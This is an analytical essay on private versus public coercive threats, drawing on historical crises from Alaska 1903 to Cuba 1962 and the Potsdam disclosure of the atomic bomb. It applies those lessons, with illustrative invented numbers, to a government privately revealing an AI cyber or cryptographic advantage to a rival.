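A few weeks after the conversation with Kroll, Washington and Moscow were exchanging public and private threats over Cuba, and records from both governments are now open. Khrushchev had decided in the spring to secretly station nuclear missiles on the island. On 4 September, after a Republican senator publicised rumours about them, Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union installed offensive missiles there, but the first of them were already at sea.

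Kennedy did not issue this warning to tie his hands. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that the administration had issued it for domestic political reasons and had not expected Khrushchev to do anything so reckless. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, Bundy recalled that nobody had thought it necessary to consider what to do if the Soviets disregarded it.

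Photographs of the missile sites reached Kennedy on 16 October. He told his advisers, half joking, that he should have said "we don't care" the month before, but that now that he had given a warning, doing nothing would increase the risks. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, called the missiles mainly a domestic political problem. McNamara noted that the government had promised to act but had not said how, which left room for surveillance and a blockade.

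On 22 October Kennedy demanded on television that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, as a first step. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, a study of coercive diplomacy, any public demand was bound to put Khrushchev's prestige at stake, and Kennedy was anxious to leave him a way to back down. But silence would have suited Khrushchev better, since Snyder and Borghard report that he expected Kennedy to say nothing until after the November congressional elections, by which time the missiles would be ready to fire. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, feared that Moscow would announce the missiles first and so commit itself to keeping them.

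Khrushchev wrote privately on 26 October, offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day, in a public broadcast, he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. That same day a Soviet officer in Cuba had an American U-2 spy plane shot down, killing its pilot.

Kennedy was willing to give up the obsolete missiles in Turkey, but only in secret, because his allies would have thought him an unreliable protector if he did so openly. Khrushchev's foreign policy assistant, Oleg Troyanovsky, later said that it had never occurred to anyone in Moscow that publicity would make the trade harder for the White House.

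That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. In Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, the attorney general says that the president is under strong pressure to return fire if the Soviets shoot at American planes again, that a chain reaction could follow, and that the United States is determined to get rid of the missile bases, by bombing them if necessary. He asks for an answer the next day but calls this a request, not an ultimatum. He also says that the missiles in Turkey can be removed within four or five months if Moscow keeps the arrangement secret. In his own memorandum, Robert Kennedy is more guarded about Turkey but states the threat just as plainly.

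Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on Moscow radio the next day, 28 October. He had begun to retreat before the private message, according to notes of the Soviet leadership's meetings taken by the party official Vladimir Malin. On 22 October, before Kennedy's speech, he was already worried that an American attack on Cuba could grow into a large war. By 25 October, after the speech and the start of the blockade but two days before the meeting with Dobrynin, he was proposing to his colleagues that they remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade. He demanded more on 27 October, when an invasion seemed less likely to him.

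The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali concluded that Khrushchev had decided to accept Kennedy's terms on 28 October before he heard about Robert Kennedy's offer. Dobrynin's report arrived during the Soviet leadership's meeting that day and made the reply more urgent. On this evidence, the private threat sped up a decision that the blockade and the danger of war had largely produced, and the promise about Turkey made that decision easier to accept.

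Scholars disagree about whether the Cuban missile crisis shows audience costs at work. Snyder and Borghard accept that the Kennedys feared punishment at home. The day after the speech, Robert Kennedy told the president that he would have been impeached if he had not acted, and the president agreed. But before Kennedy threatened anything, 70 percent of the public already wanted tougher measures against Cuba, though not war. They therefore treat the cost of breaking a threat as secondary to the cost of tolerating the missiles. Slantchev's draft defines audience costs more broadly, to include punishment for abandoning a cause that citizens believe in, so the impeachment Kennedy feared could count as one.

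Trachtenberg and Slantchev also disagree about what Moscow understood. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had warned Khrushchev that missiles in Cuba would cause a political explosion in the United States. Trachtenberg gives this little weight because Khrushchev wasn't particularly interested. Slantchev objects that Trachtenberg relies on a single ambassador's opinion from the Eastern Crisis, which counts against the theory, but dismisses a foreign minister's opinion that supports it. Gromyko spoke well before Kennedy's public warning of 4 September, though, so he must have meant American anger at the missiles, not the political damage Kennedy would suffer if he failed to carry out a threat. On 22 October the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, suggested that Kennedy's coming speech was an election stunt, so thinking about American voters did not always make Soviet leaders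 take Kennedy more seriously.

Framel's master's thesis on the Cuban missile crisis found that the private and public signals differed little, and that both leaders thought the other's private messages were closer to his real intentions. This agrees with the Berlin results. But the crisis fits Kurizaki's model poorly, because secrecy protected the threatener rather than the target. Khrushchev, the target, retreated publicly and could point only to the promise not to invade, while the United States made its concession in private. Katagiri and Min write that the retreat permanently weakened Khrushchev's influence.

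The United States nonetheless kept the secret promise. When Khrushchev tried to put it in writing, Robert Kennedy handed the letter back, telling Dobrynin that such a document could damage his political career. The missiles left Turkey by April 1963, but a timeline on Teach with Movies (2019) dates the withdrawal of the public promise to 14 December 1962. Yarhi-Milo's argument about secret reassurance may explain part of the contrast, since Moscow could have embarrassed the Kennedys by publishing the secret promise, but that promise was also easy to keep.

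Robert Kennedy's message may also have been persuasive because much of it was about events slipping out of control. Dobbs, drawing on archives and interviews with veterans on both sides, argues that the real danger of war came from incidents that neither leader could fully control. A leader who warns of such a danger does not need to convince anyone that he is willing to start a war, and the destruction of the U-2 had just made the danger plausible. Recent historians surveyed in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* tend to attribute the outcome partly to luck, which is a reason not to treat the exchange as a model of coercion.

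### Alaska, 1903

Kurizaki's own example better illustrates how secrecy can help a target yield. The United States and Britain, which still handled Canada's foreign relations, disagreed about the border between Alaska and Canada. The Klondike gold rush had made the coastal inlets there valuable because they gave access to the goldfields. In 1902 President Theodore Roosevelt quietly sent more troops to southern Alaska. The next year the two governments agreed to refer the dispute to a tribunal of three jurists from each side.

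In July 1903 Roosevelt wrote to Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Supreme Court justice who was visiting England, that if the tribunal failed to agree he would ask Congress for the means to draw the boundary the United States claimed, without regard to Britain or Canada. Holmes showed the letter to the colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, as Roosevelt had intended, and American diplomats gave British ministers similar hints. In October the British member, Lord Alverstone, sided with the three Americans on most of the dispute, and the two Canadian members refused to sign the decision.

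British ministers could therefore present the result as a judge's ruling. If Roosevelt had made the same threat in a speech, they would have had to explain to Parliament why they were giving way to it. In Kurizaki's model, the advantage of secrecy is that the threatened government can give way without having to justify it at home.

The private threat may not have been necessary, since Alverstone insisted that he had decided on the law and the American claim was the stronger one on several points. Conceding was also unusually easy for Britain, which wanted American friendship as it grew more worried about Germany. The people angriest about the outcome were Canadians, who had no vote in British elections.

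### Korea, 1950, and Vietnam, 1969

China's warning in the Korean War was sincere, but it failed to keep American troops out of North Korea. In the early hours of 3 October 1950, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. He said that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea, but not if only South Korean troops did. India passed the warning on to Britain and the United States. American troops crossed the parallel within days, and Chinese forces began entering Korea on 19 October.

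Beijing and Washington had no diplomatic relations, so Zhou needed an intermediary. He chose Panikkar, whom the Americans distrusted. President Truman believed that Panikkar had often served the Chinese Communists' interests. The United Nations was also about to vote on Korea, and Truman suspected that Zhou's private message was meant to influence the vote.

Washington also discounted Zhou's public statement on 30 September that China would not stand by while imperialists invaded its neighbour, so secrecy was not the main problem. China could have made its threat more believable by letting its troops be seen moving into position. American intelligence knew that large forces were in Manchuria but thought they were more likely to be there for defence. Chinese units later crossed the border at night, because surprise mattered more to them than persuasion. Zhou was threatening something his government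 had not yet decided to do. According to Soviet documents, Mao told the Soviet ambassador on 2 October that China would not send troops for the time being.

In 1969 Nixon tried to end the Vietnam War on American terms by issuing a private ultimatum. In July he wrote to North Vietnam's president, Ho Chi Minh, through a French intermediary, Jean Sainteny, and set a deadline of 1 November for progress in the peace talks. Kissinger repeated the deadline to a North Vietnamese negotiator in Paris on 4 August and warned of measures of the gravest consequence. Ho made no concessions in his reply.

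In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces around the world, and nuclear-armed B-52s flew patrols in the far north. He wanted Soviet intelligence, but not the American public, to notice the alert, so that Moscow would press Hanoi to compromise. Historians have found no clear sign that Moscow connected the alert with Vietnam. Nixon had by then shelved his plan for a major attack on the North, and his deadline for Hanoi passed without one.

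Voters had never heard of Nixon's deadline, so they could not punish him for missing it. Hanoi also had public reasons to doubt the threat. Nixon had begun withdrawing troops that summer, and huge antiwar demonstrations took place on 15 October. On 3 November he asked the "silent majority" for support in a televised speech. Katagiri and Min note that North Vietnam, which could also hear the speech, accused him of trying to undermine the secret talks.

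### What the successes had in common

The table sets the four cases side by side.

| Case | Who carried the message | What the target had to do | Military moves the target could see | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, 1903 | Holmes and American diplomats | Accept a tribunal's ruling | A small reinforcement | Yielded |
| Korea, 1950 | Indian ambassador | Keep American troops south of the parallel | Troops in Manchuria, apparently defensive | Resisted |
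| Cuba, 1962 | The president's brother | Remove missiles in exchange for two promises | Blockade and preparations to invade | Yielded |
| Vietnam, 1969 | French intermediary, then Kissinger | Make major concessions in a war | Troop withdrawals and an unexplained alert | Resisted |

The envoy's standing clearly mattered in Korea, where Washington could discount the warning because it distrusted the messenger. It can't explain the outcome in Vietnam, because nobody doubted that Kissinger spoke for Nixon. Precision was not enough either, since Zhou had named the exact act that would bring China into the war. Robert Kennedy, by contrast, was careful to say that he was not delivering an ultimatum. Nixon set an exact deadline but never said what would follow it.

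Military moves that match the message explain the outcomes better, as the Berlin results would suggest. Snyder and Borghard give further examples, including a dispute over Trieste in 1945 and a fatal clash in Korea's demilitarised zone in 1976, in which American protests or threats achieved nothing until American forces moved. But an opponent can misread a move that comes without an explanation. In October 1973, during an Arab-Israeli war, the United States put its forces worldwide on alert to warn Moscow against intervening. According to Katagiri and Min, the alert puzzled Soviet leaders, many of whom thought Nixon wanted to distract Americans from Watergate. Private messages then helped settle the matter.

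The targets that yielded also had something to accept besides defeat. Britain had a court ruling and Khrushchev had a promise that Cuba would be safe, whereas Zhou and Nixon each asked an opponent to give up a central war aim for nothing comparable in return. Four famous cases are not enough to separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the military moves.

As in the crisis datasets, private threats that worked may be missing. Governments also choose which threats to keep private, which further distorts the comparison with public ones. In *Going Private* (2004), Matthew Baum argued that an attentive public makes a president's threats more credible but also makes failure more politically damaging. Presidents therefore have reason to keep a crisis private when the stakes are too low to justify that risk. If he is right, private threats come disproportionately from disputes that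 presidents care less about, and should fail more often even if secrecy does no harm. Cuba fits Baum's argument, since Kennedy went public over something he considered vital. Vietnam is a counterexample because it was the most important issue of Nixon's presidency, yet he kept the ultimatum secret, probably because many Americans would have objected to the escalation it threatened.

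## Telling an adversary in private about a secret weapon

The private messages in the Cuban, Korean and Vietnamese cases were about what a government would do. A government can also privately tell a rival about its own capabilities, such as a new weapon or the ability to find the rival's submarines. Such a disclosure may come without a threat, and it needs a different kind of proof.

### Proof of means and proof of will

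A government that has a new weapon can test it in front of the rival's officers, let inspectors examine it, or, if the weapon is a broken code, read the rival's own messages back to it. A government without the weapon can't do these things, so the rival can believe the evidence even if lying carries no penalty. Willingness to fight is harder to prove because the decision is still to be made, and a leader who sincerely intends to fight may change his mind. All he can do beforehand is make backing down more damaging to himself, which is what audience costs do.

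Audience costs therefore affect a leader's willingness to carry out a threat but have little effect on his ability to do so. A president who publicly stakes his office on a threat has a new reason to carry it out, but his speech does not make an untested missile work. Voters might punish a leader for boasting of a weapon that turned out not to exist, but they can seldom check, and the government can refuse to discuss the matter on grounds of secrecy.

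Doubts about a threatener's capability and doubts about its will compound each other. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls Henry Kissinger's formula, in which deterrence is the product of capability, will and the opponent's belief in both. Suppose a target yields to a private threat only if it thinks the chance of the threat being carried out is above 0.4, as in the example based on Kurizaki's model. It puts the chance that the threatener's new weapon works at 0.5, and the chance that the threatener would use a working one at 0.6. The combined chance is 0.3, so the target resists. A successful test raises the combined chance to 0.6, and the target yields. If the threatener instead made a vow that raised the estimate of its will to 0.75, but left the weapon untested, the combined chance would be 0.375 and the target would still resist.

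A display is weaker proof than a test because appearances can mislead. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who observed that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck. American ships looked tame because they stored their missiles inside the hull, which was better engineering.

### Potsdam, 24 July 1945

In July 1945 Truman, Stalin and Churchill, the British prime minister, met at Potsdam, outside Berlin, to settle the postwar order. American scientists had tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July. The Americans and British had kept the project from Stalin, although he was their ally and had promised to join the war against Japan. After the formal session on 24 July, Truman walked round the table and told Stalin about the new weapon.

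Nobody has found an official record of the conversation, but the State Department's *Editor's Note* includes several recollections of it. Truman remembered casually mentioning "a new weapon of unusual destructive force". According to his secretary of state, James Byrnes, Truman said he had told Stalin about a new bomb, far more destructive than any other, which the United States would use very soon unless Japan surrendered. Stalin showed little curiosity in all these versions. Truman recalled him saying he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese.

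The sources even disagree about who was present. Churchill, watching from about five yards away, saw Truman and Stalin with their interpreters, but according to a US Energy Department history on OSTI, its online archive, Truman went without one. Charles Bohlen, Truman's interpreter, later explained that Truman had left him behind to make the remark seem unimportant and had relied on Stalin's interpreter, which fits both accounts.

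Truman could have said much more. In his diary for the next day, he wrote that thirteen pounds of explosive had destroyed a steel tower, dug a crater 1,200 feet across and made a flash visible for more than 200 miles (reproduced on the US National Archives' teaching site, DocsTeach, 1945). The accounts of what he told Stalin include none of these details, nor the word "atomic". Truman thought Stalin had missed the point. On the back of a photograph now in the Truman Library, he wrote that Stalin had smiled and thanked him but "did not know what I was talking about".

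He was wrong about that. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were among the Soviet intelligence sources at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In June Fuchs had given a courier a description of the plutonium bomb and told him that a test was coming. The Soviet Union also had its own small bomb project, which the physicist Igor Kurchatov had led since 1943.

Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who was at Potsdam, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin told his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, about the conversation that evening. Molotov thought the Americans were raising their price. Stalin replied that they would have to tell Kurchatov to hurry. On 20 August, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put a special committee under his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme. The first Soviet bomb, which closely followed the American plutonium design,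 exploded in August 1949.

Historians disagree about how much Stalin understood at Potsdam. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* that he knew of the American project but did not grasp its political importance until Hiroshima. On this reading, Soviet policy changed because of the bombing rather than the remark at Potsdam, which would explain why the large commitment of money and labour came only in August. Zhukov's story suggests a quicker reaction, but he published it more than twenty years later.

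Historians also dispute Truman's purpose. Gar Alperovitz argued that American leaders valued the bomb largely as a means of making the Soviet Union more manageable in Europe. Barton Bernstein and others think those leaders mainly wanted to end the war and saw any effect on Moscow as a bonus. Truman's remark was a compromise between full disclosure and silence, which would have looked like bad faith once the bomb fell. In June a committee of his advisers had recommended telling Stalin that the weapon existed and that the United States expected to use it against Japan, but refusing him the details.

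At Potsdam, Truman made no demand and offered no proof, and Stalin needed no proof because he had spies. The episode is therefore poor evidence on whether a private claim without proof can persuade a rival. It is better evidence that the sender can misjudge what the receiver has understood, since Truman thought Stalin's calm reaction meant he did not grasp what he had been told.

The London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945 shows more clearly the difference between having a weapon and being willing to use it. By then nobody could doubt that the bomb worked, and Byrnes hoped that it would make the Soviet side more accommodating. Molotov joked about it and gave no ground, and the conference ended without agreement. The Soviet leaders had no reason to think that Washington would use the bomb over who governed Romania and Bulgaria.

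### When a secret is worth revealing

The atomic bomb still worked after Stalin learned of it, but some weapons work only while the enemy is unaware of the weakness they exploit. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long call these clandestine capabilities. For example, a method of disabling missiles through a flaw in their software may stop working once the enemy repairs the flaw.

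Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, explain why secret weapons are hard to use for political ends. A state gets no deterrence from a capability it keeps hidden. If it tells a rival, without proof, that it can find the rival's submarines, the rival is likely to scoff, as an American general in the film *Dr. Strangelove* does when he dismisses news of a Soviet doomsday machine as a trick. If the state proves the claim, it may show the rival what to repair.

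Most earlier scholars concluded that states would nearly always keep secret military capabilities hidden. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a state in a long peacetime competition can sometimes benefit from revealing one, depending on whether it has other means of doing the same job and how readily the rival could respond.

An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. Suppose a secret capability is worth 10 to its owner in a war, and revealing it gives the rival either an 80 percent or a 30 percent chance of neutralising it before the war. If the owner has a substitute, it loses only 3 when the capability is neutralised.

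| | Rival likely to adapt (80%) | Rival unlikely to adapt (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute | Expected loss 8 | Expected loss 3 |
| Substitute available | Expected loss 2.4 | Expected loss 0.9 |

A political gain worth 1 would justify revealing the capability only in the bottom-right case, while a gain worth 5 would justify it in every case except the top left.

Green and Long's examples come from the corners of this table. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The programme had no equivalent and the Soviets could fix the weakness fairly easily, so Washington kept it secret. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released its intercepts of Soviet air defence radio to prove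 that Moscow was lying. The release exposed a useful but ordinary source, and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist the expense of changing its procedures.

In *International Security*'s 2021 podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, Long doubted that revealing a secret capability in a crisis achieves much unless the state can make its gains last. A rival might back away from a territorial dispute, spend two years repairing its weaknesses and then return. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, sees more use for revealing capabilities in a crisis, when doing so can replace military action, lower the risks of brinkmanship or make up for weakness on the battlefield.

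### What the submarine contest shows

Green and Long tested their argument on American efforts to find Soviet missile submarines. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green 2015) describes the method, which depended on how sound travels in water. Sound slows as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the layer where they travel slowest and can follow it for hundreds of miles. American hydrophones on the seabed picked up the submarines' noise and gave a rough position, which aircraft and attack submarines then narrowed down. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States, and American submarines could wait for them there. The Americans followed so closely that there were at least three collisions in 1970 alone.

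Washington closely guarded its ability to track Soviet submarines in the 1960s. Tracking gave a warning of Soviet preparations for war that no other source could match, and officials feared that the Soviets would build quieter boats if they learned of it. The Soviets did learn of it, from a spy ring run by John Walker, an American naval officer. Their navy then moved its missile submarines into protected waters near home, called bastions. The Walker ring may not have been the whole cause. Holmes attributes the move to the general improvement in Western submarine-hunting, and adds that longer-range missiles let the Soviets act on an old preference for defence.

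By the 1980s the US Navy had recovered some of its ability to find Soviet submarines, and its chiefs now talked about this fairly openly, including in testimony to Congress. Long says they were confident that Soviet industry could not build truly quiet submarines even if it knew what was wrong. One former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American industrial power, so they would see it was too high to climb.

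That confidence was partly misplaced. According to Owen Cote's history of the contest, the Soviet Union was deploying much quieter attack submarines by the mid-1980s, which suggests that governments are not good at forecasting how fast a rival will adapt. The evidence also comes from two periods of one contest. Walker had been selling secrets for years when the admirals spoke, so they gave away less than they thought. Because they spoke in public, the case supports revealing a capability openly but does not test private disclosure to a single rival.

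*Lies Your High School History Teacher Told You About Nukes* (Fisher and Taub, 2017) summarises another article by Green and Long, which drew on internal Soviet documents. American advances in missiles and intelligence made Moscow fear a strike that would destroy its nuclear forces before it could retaliate. Moscow responded by shortening the time it needed to launch, which made an accidental war more likely, and by building missiles that threatened Western Europe. Fear of American capability burdened the Soviet Union, but it also made the United States less safe.

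Soviet officers also inferred American intentions from American capabilities. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes interviews in which former officials recalled that American missile deployments had convinced the high command that the missiles were for a first strike. When a government proves that it could disarm a rival, it does not show whether it intends to, and the rival may assume that it does.

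### What privacy changes

A private disclosure carries several of the same risks as a public one. The rival can still adapt once it knows of the weakness. It may also learn that such a weapon is possible. After the New Mexico test, Soviet scientists who had the American design knew that they were copying a bomb that worked, which spared them dead ends. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) challenged Green and Long on this danger of spreading technology. The rival may also disbelieve the disclosure, or suspect that the sender wants it to waste money. That suspicion would be reasonable, since Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* lists provoking competitors into spending on countermeasures among the uses of a partial disclosure.

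A state can lower the risk that a rival adapts to a weapon by showing what the weapon does and hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets see that the technology was real while feeding them false details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft. But a rival that later discovers such a deception has good reason to distrust the next disclosure.

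Private disclosure does help limit reactions from the adversary's public and from third states. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, Eisenhower was calmer than Congress and the press, partly because he had spy-plane photographs of Soviet missile sites. Public alarm still pushed him into spending more on missiles and science. Third states respond to open displays too. By the end of 1945 France had founded an atomic energy agency and Britain had approved a research establishment, and both countries went on to build bombs. But a show of strength can also attract allies, as Holmes points out, and the discloser gives up that benefit by keeping quiet. If the secret gets out, those allies will ask why the discloser told the adversary first.

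Telling a rival in private also lets it keep its dignity, which is the central advantage in Kurizaki's account of efficient secrecy. At Potsdam, Stalin could say he was glad to hear of the weapon and return to his villa without seeming to have been threatened. After Hiroshima, Holloway argues, Soviet leaders thought they had to look unafraid, and this was part of the reason Molotov was so stubborn in London.

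## Telling one rival government in private about an AI advantage

There is no public record of a government telling one rival in private that it has an advantage in artificial intelligence (AI). It may have happened without the public knowing, since a rival that quietly gave way would have good reason not to mention it. Predictions of how a rival would react have to rely on older crises, experiments and formal models, none of which involved AI.

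In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner apply Quek's four kinds of costly signal to AI and include companies among the senders. Both works address related problems, but neither documents a private disclosure of an AI advantage to a rival government.

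The phrase "AI advantage" is too broad to use as a threat, because it could mean better chips, more data centres or a more capable chatbot. One example is an unreleased model that finds flaws in the networks running a rival's power grid and armed forces faster than the rival can repair them. A government with such a model can tell the rival about it privately or announce it publicly, and can separately choose whether to make a demand in private or in public. It can also disclose its advantage without demanding anything, as Truman did at Potsdam, or say nothing.

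### Private notice to a friendly government

The nearest recent event was a disclosure by two American AI companies to their own government, not a threat or a message to a rival. While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that the companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

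VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private conversations had been going on since the summer. The companies told the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American codebreaking agency, that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it. It is unclear whether all of them did.

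On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies announced that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, but would not identify the algorithms. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

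These events show that several companies and a government can keep a discovery of this kind secret for months. The secret came out when the government chose to issue a public warning, and by 6 December a journalist had published the companies' private assessment and the request to pause. A government that sent a rival a private message about an AI model would have to expect a similar number of people to know about the model, though fewer would know about the message.

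The British confirmation suggests how a government might vouch for a capability without describing it. It probably reassured British network operators that the warning was serious. A hostile government would give it less weight, because it came from a close American ally that had heard the news from Washington.

Partial disclosure also caused alarm that officials then had to calm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of apparently mixed messages that left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was. Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares soared. A government that announced an AI advantage to impress one rival could expect other people to react too, and not always sensibly.

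### Proof that does not give the method away

A rival has little reason to believe an unsupported claim about a secret model, but some results are easy to prove. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) contrasts two attacks on cryptography that Anthropic had published. One took a few hours to break a weakened version of HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Anyone given the code can run it and see whether it recovers the keys. The other sped up an attack on a reduced form of AES, a widely used cipher. A speed-up is harder to check, because experts must confirm that even a computer-checked proof proves the right statement.

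Giving a rival the code would also reveal the method. A government could avoid this by letting the rival set the problem. The rival might encrypt a random number with a fresh key and ask the government to recover the number, or supply an isolated copy of some software and ask the government to find its flaws. A correct answer would show that the government has the capability without showing how it works.

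A demonstration is more convincing when a government without the model would find it harder to copy. Suppose the rival starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model exists, and the sender shows it one flaw in the rival's network. A government with the model can always do this, but one without it could do the same half the time through ordinary hacking, so the rival's estimate rises only to 67%. If the sender instead finds ten new flaws within a day in software that the rival chose, and a government without the model could do that only one time in twenty, the estimate rises to 95%.

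Showing a rival ten flaws that the sender's model found in its networks uses up less of the advantage than revealing most of the clandestine capabilities that Green and Long discuss, because the model can find more flaws after the rival repairs those ten. The rival's best response would be to search its own networks with its own models, so the advantage lasts only as long as the sender's model finds flaws that the rival's models miss.

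A codebreaking advantage is shorter-lived. The companies withheld their methods in December, but they also announced that the newer American encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. Any government can adopt those standards without knowing which older algorithm is vulnerable, so hiding the method does little to slow a rival's repairs. Messages an eavesdropper has already recorded would remain exposed, however.

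### The four combinations

The rival now doubts both whether the model works and whether the government would use it. If these doubts are independent, the chance of both is the probability that the model works multiplied by the probability that the government would use it, as with the untested weapon.

The other figures come from the example based on Kurizaki's model. The rival yields when the combined chance is above 0.4 for a private demand or 0.7 for a public one. The rival puts the chance that the threatener is willing to act at 0.45. A public threat raises this to 0.62 if it deters half of the bluffers, or to 0.80 if it deters four in five.

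Both the private and the public demand are less likely to work if the rival doubts that the model exists. The private demand works only if the rival is at least 89 percent sure that it does (0.4 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89). The public demand requires about 88 percent certainty even when it deters four in five bluffers, and if it deters only half of them, it fails however good the proof is. An unsupported claim that the rival thinks is as likely to be true as false fails in every case.

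Suppose, then, that the government always gives the rival the ten-flaw demonstration in private, whatever it announces to the world. The rival is 95 percent sure that the model works. Two further assumptions separate the cases:

- A leader who keeps the model secret can't say in public what he would do with it. His public threat is vague and deters half of the bluffers, while a leader who has announced the model can be specific and deters four in five.
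- If the world knows about the model but not about the demand, there is an even chance that the rival's citizens guess why their government gave way. This raises the chance needed for it to yield from 0.4 to 0.55.

| The model | The demand | Chance the rival puts on the threat | Chance needed for it to yield | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed privately | Private | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yields |
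| Disclosed privately | Public | 0.59 | 0.70 | Resists |
| Announced publicly | Private | 0.43 | 0.55 | Resists |
| Announced publicly | Public | 0.76 | 0.70 | Yields |

The numbers are invented, and modest changes would alter the answers. They illustrate why a mixture of secrecy and publicity can do worse than either alone.

If the sender both reveals its advantage and makes its threat in private, the rival learns a lot about what the sender can do but almost nothing about whether it would carry out the threat. The rival yields because a private concession does it little harm, as was the case for Britain over Alaska. Voters could not punish the sender for backing down. Officials, company executives and perhaps a few allies would know, and Weeks's work on autocracies suggests that small groups of insiders can hold a leader to a threat. But the rival would have to know who these insiders are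 and what they think. The rival also resists if it thinks the chance that its concession will leak is above about 9 percent, compared with about 17 percent when nobody doubted the capability.

If a leader reveals the advantage to the rival in private but makes the demand in public, voters hear the threat but can't see the capability behind it. If he later retreats, he can tell them that secret information changed the picture, and they can't check whether that's true. In Levy and colleagues' experiments, a justification of that kind removed the penalty for backing out. The encryption warnings left outside specialists in a similar position. Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the public, the security community and policymakers had only breadcrumbs to work from, and that those who knew more were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. A rival that understands this should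 not expect the leader to face a large audience cost for abandoning a threat based on a secret weapon. The rival also has to obey or defy the demand in front of its own citizens, who can't see why it should obey.

If the sender announces the model publicly but makes its demand in private, its voters can't punish it for dropping the demand unless the rival publishes it. The announcement also makes it harder for the rival to concede quietly, because a government that makes an unexplained concession a month after its adversary announced a new cyber weapon will face awkward questions at home. Third states react to the announcement too, by starting their own programmes or seeking the sender's protection.

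*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Beijing privately feared a closed American model to which it had no access. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named that model and one of OpenAI's as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He did not accuse anyone of using them against China. If Washington now sent Beijing a private demand based on such a model, much of the capability behind it would already be known.

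If both the threat and the AI advantage are public, the threatener's voters know what their leader has promised and what he would need to do it, so they can tell afterwards whether he kept his word. This commits him most firmly, but it also humiliates the rival most and brings in allies, markets and other rivals. The result also depends on a large audience cost. In the earlier example, a public threat raised the sceptical target's belief from 0.35 to 0.73, just enough for it to yield. With a 5 percent doubt about the model, that belief falls to 0.69 and the sceptical target resists as well.

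### Raising belief in the sender's will

A private message about an AI model leaves the rival guessing about the sender's intentions unless something else reveals them. Trager argues that Germany's private warning to Russia was informative because it put a valuable relationship at risk. American and Chinese leaders created something similar that a threat could put at risk when they agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, which Xinhua announced in *Urgent* (2026). In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a dialogue in which the two countries would share testing methods, and also a direct alert channel for serious incidents.

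By Trager's reasoning, a threat that endangered this dialogue would show Beijing that the issue mattered to Washington, since a government that cared little would not risk the dialogue. But losing it would be minor compared with a Franco-Russian alliance against Germany, so the signal would probably be weak. Sending the threat through the incident channel would be a mistake, because the next time one side reported that a system had got out of control, the other would wonder whether the report was a disguised demand.

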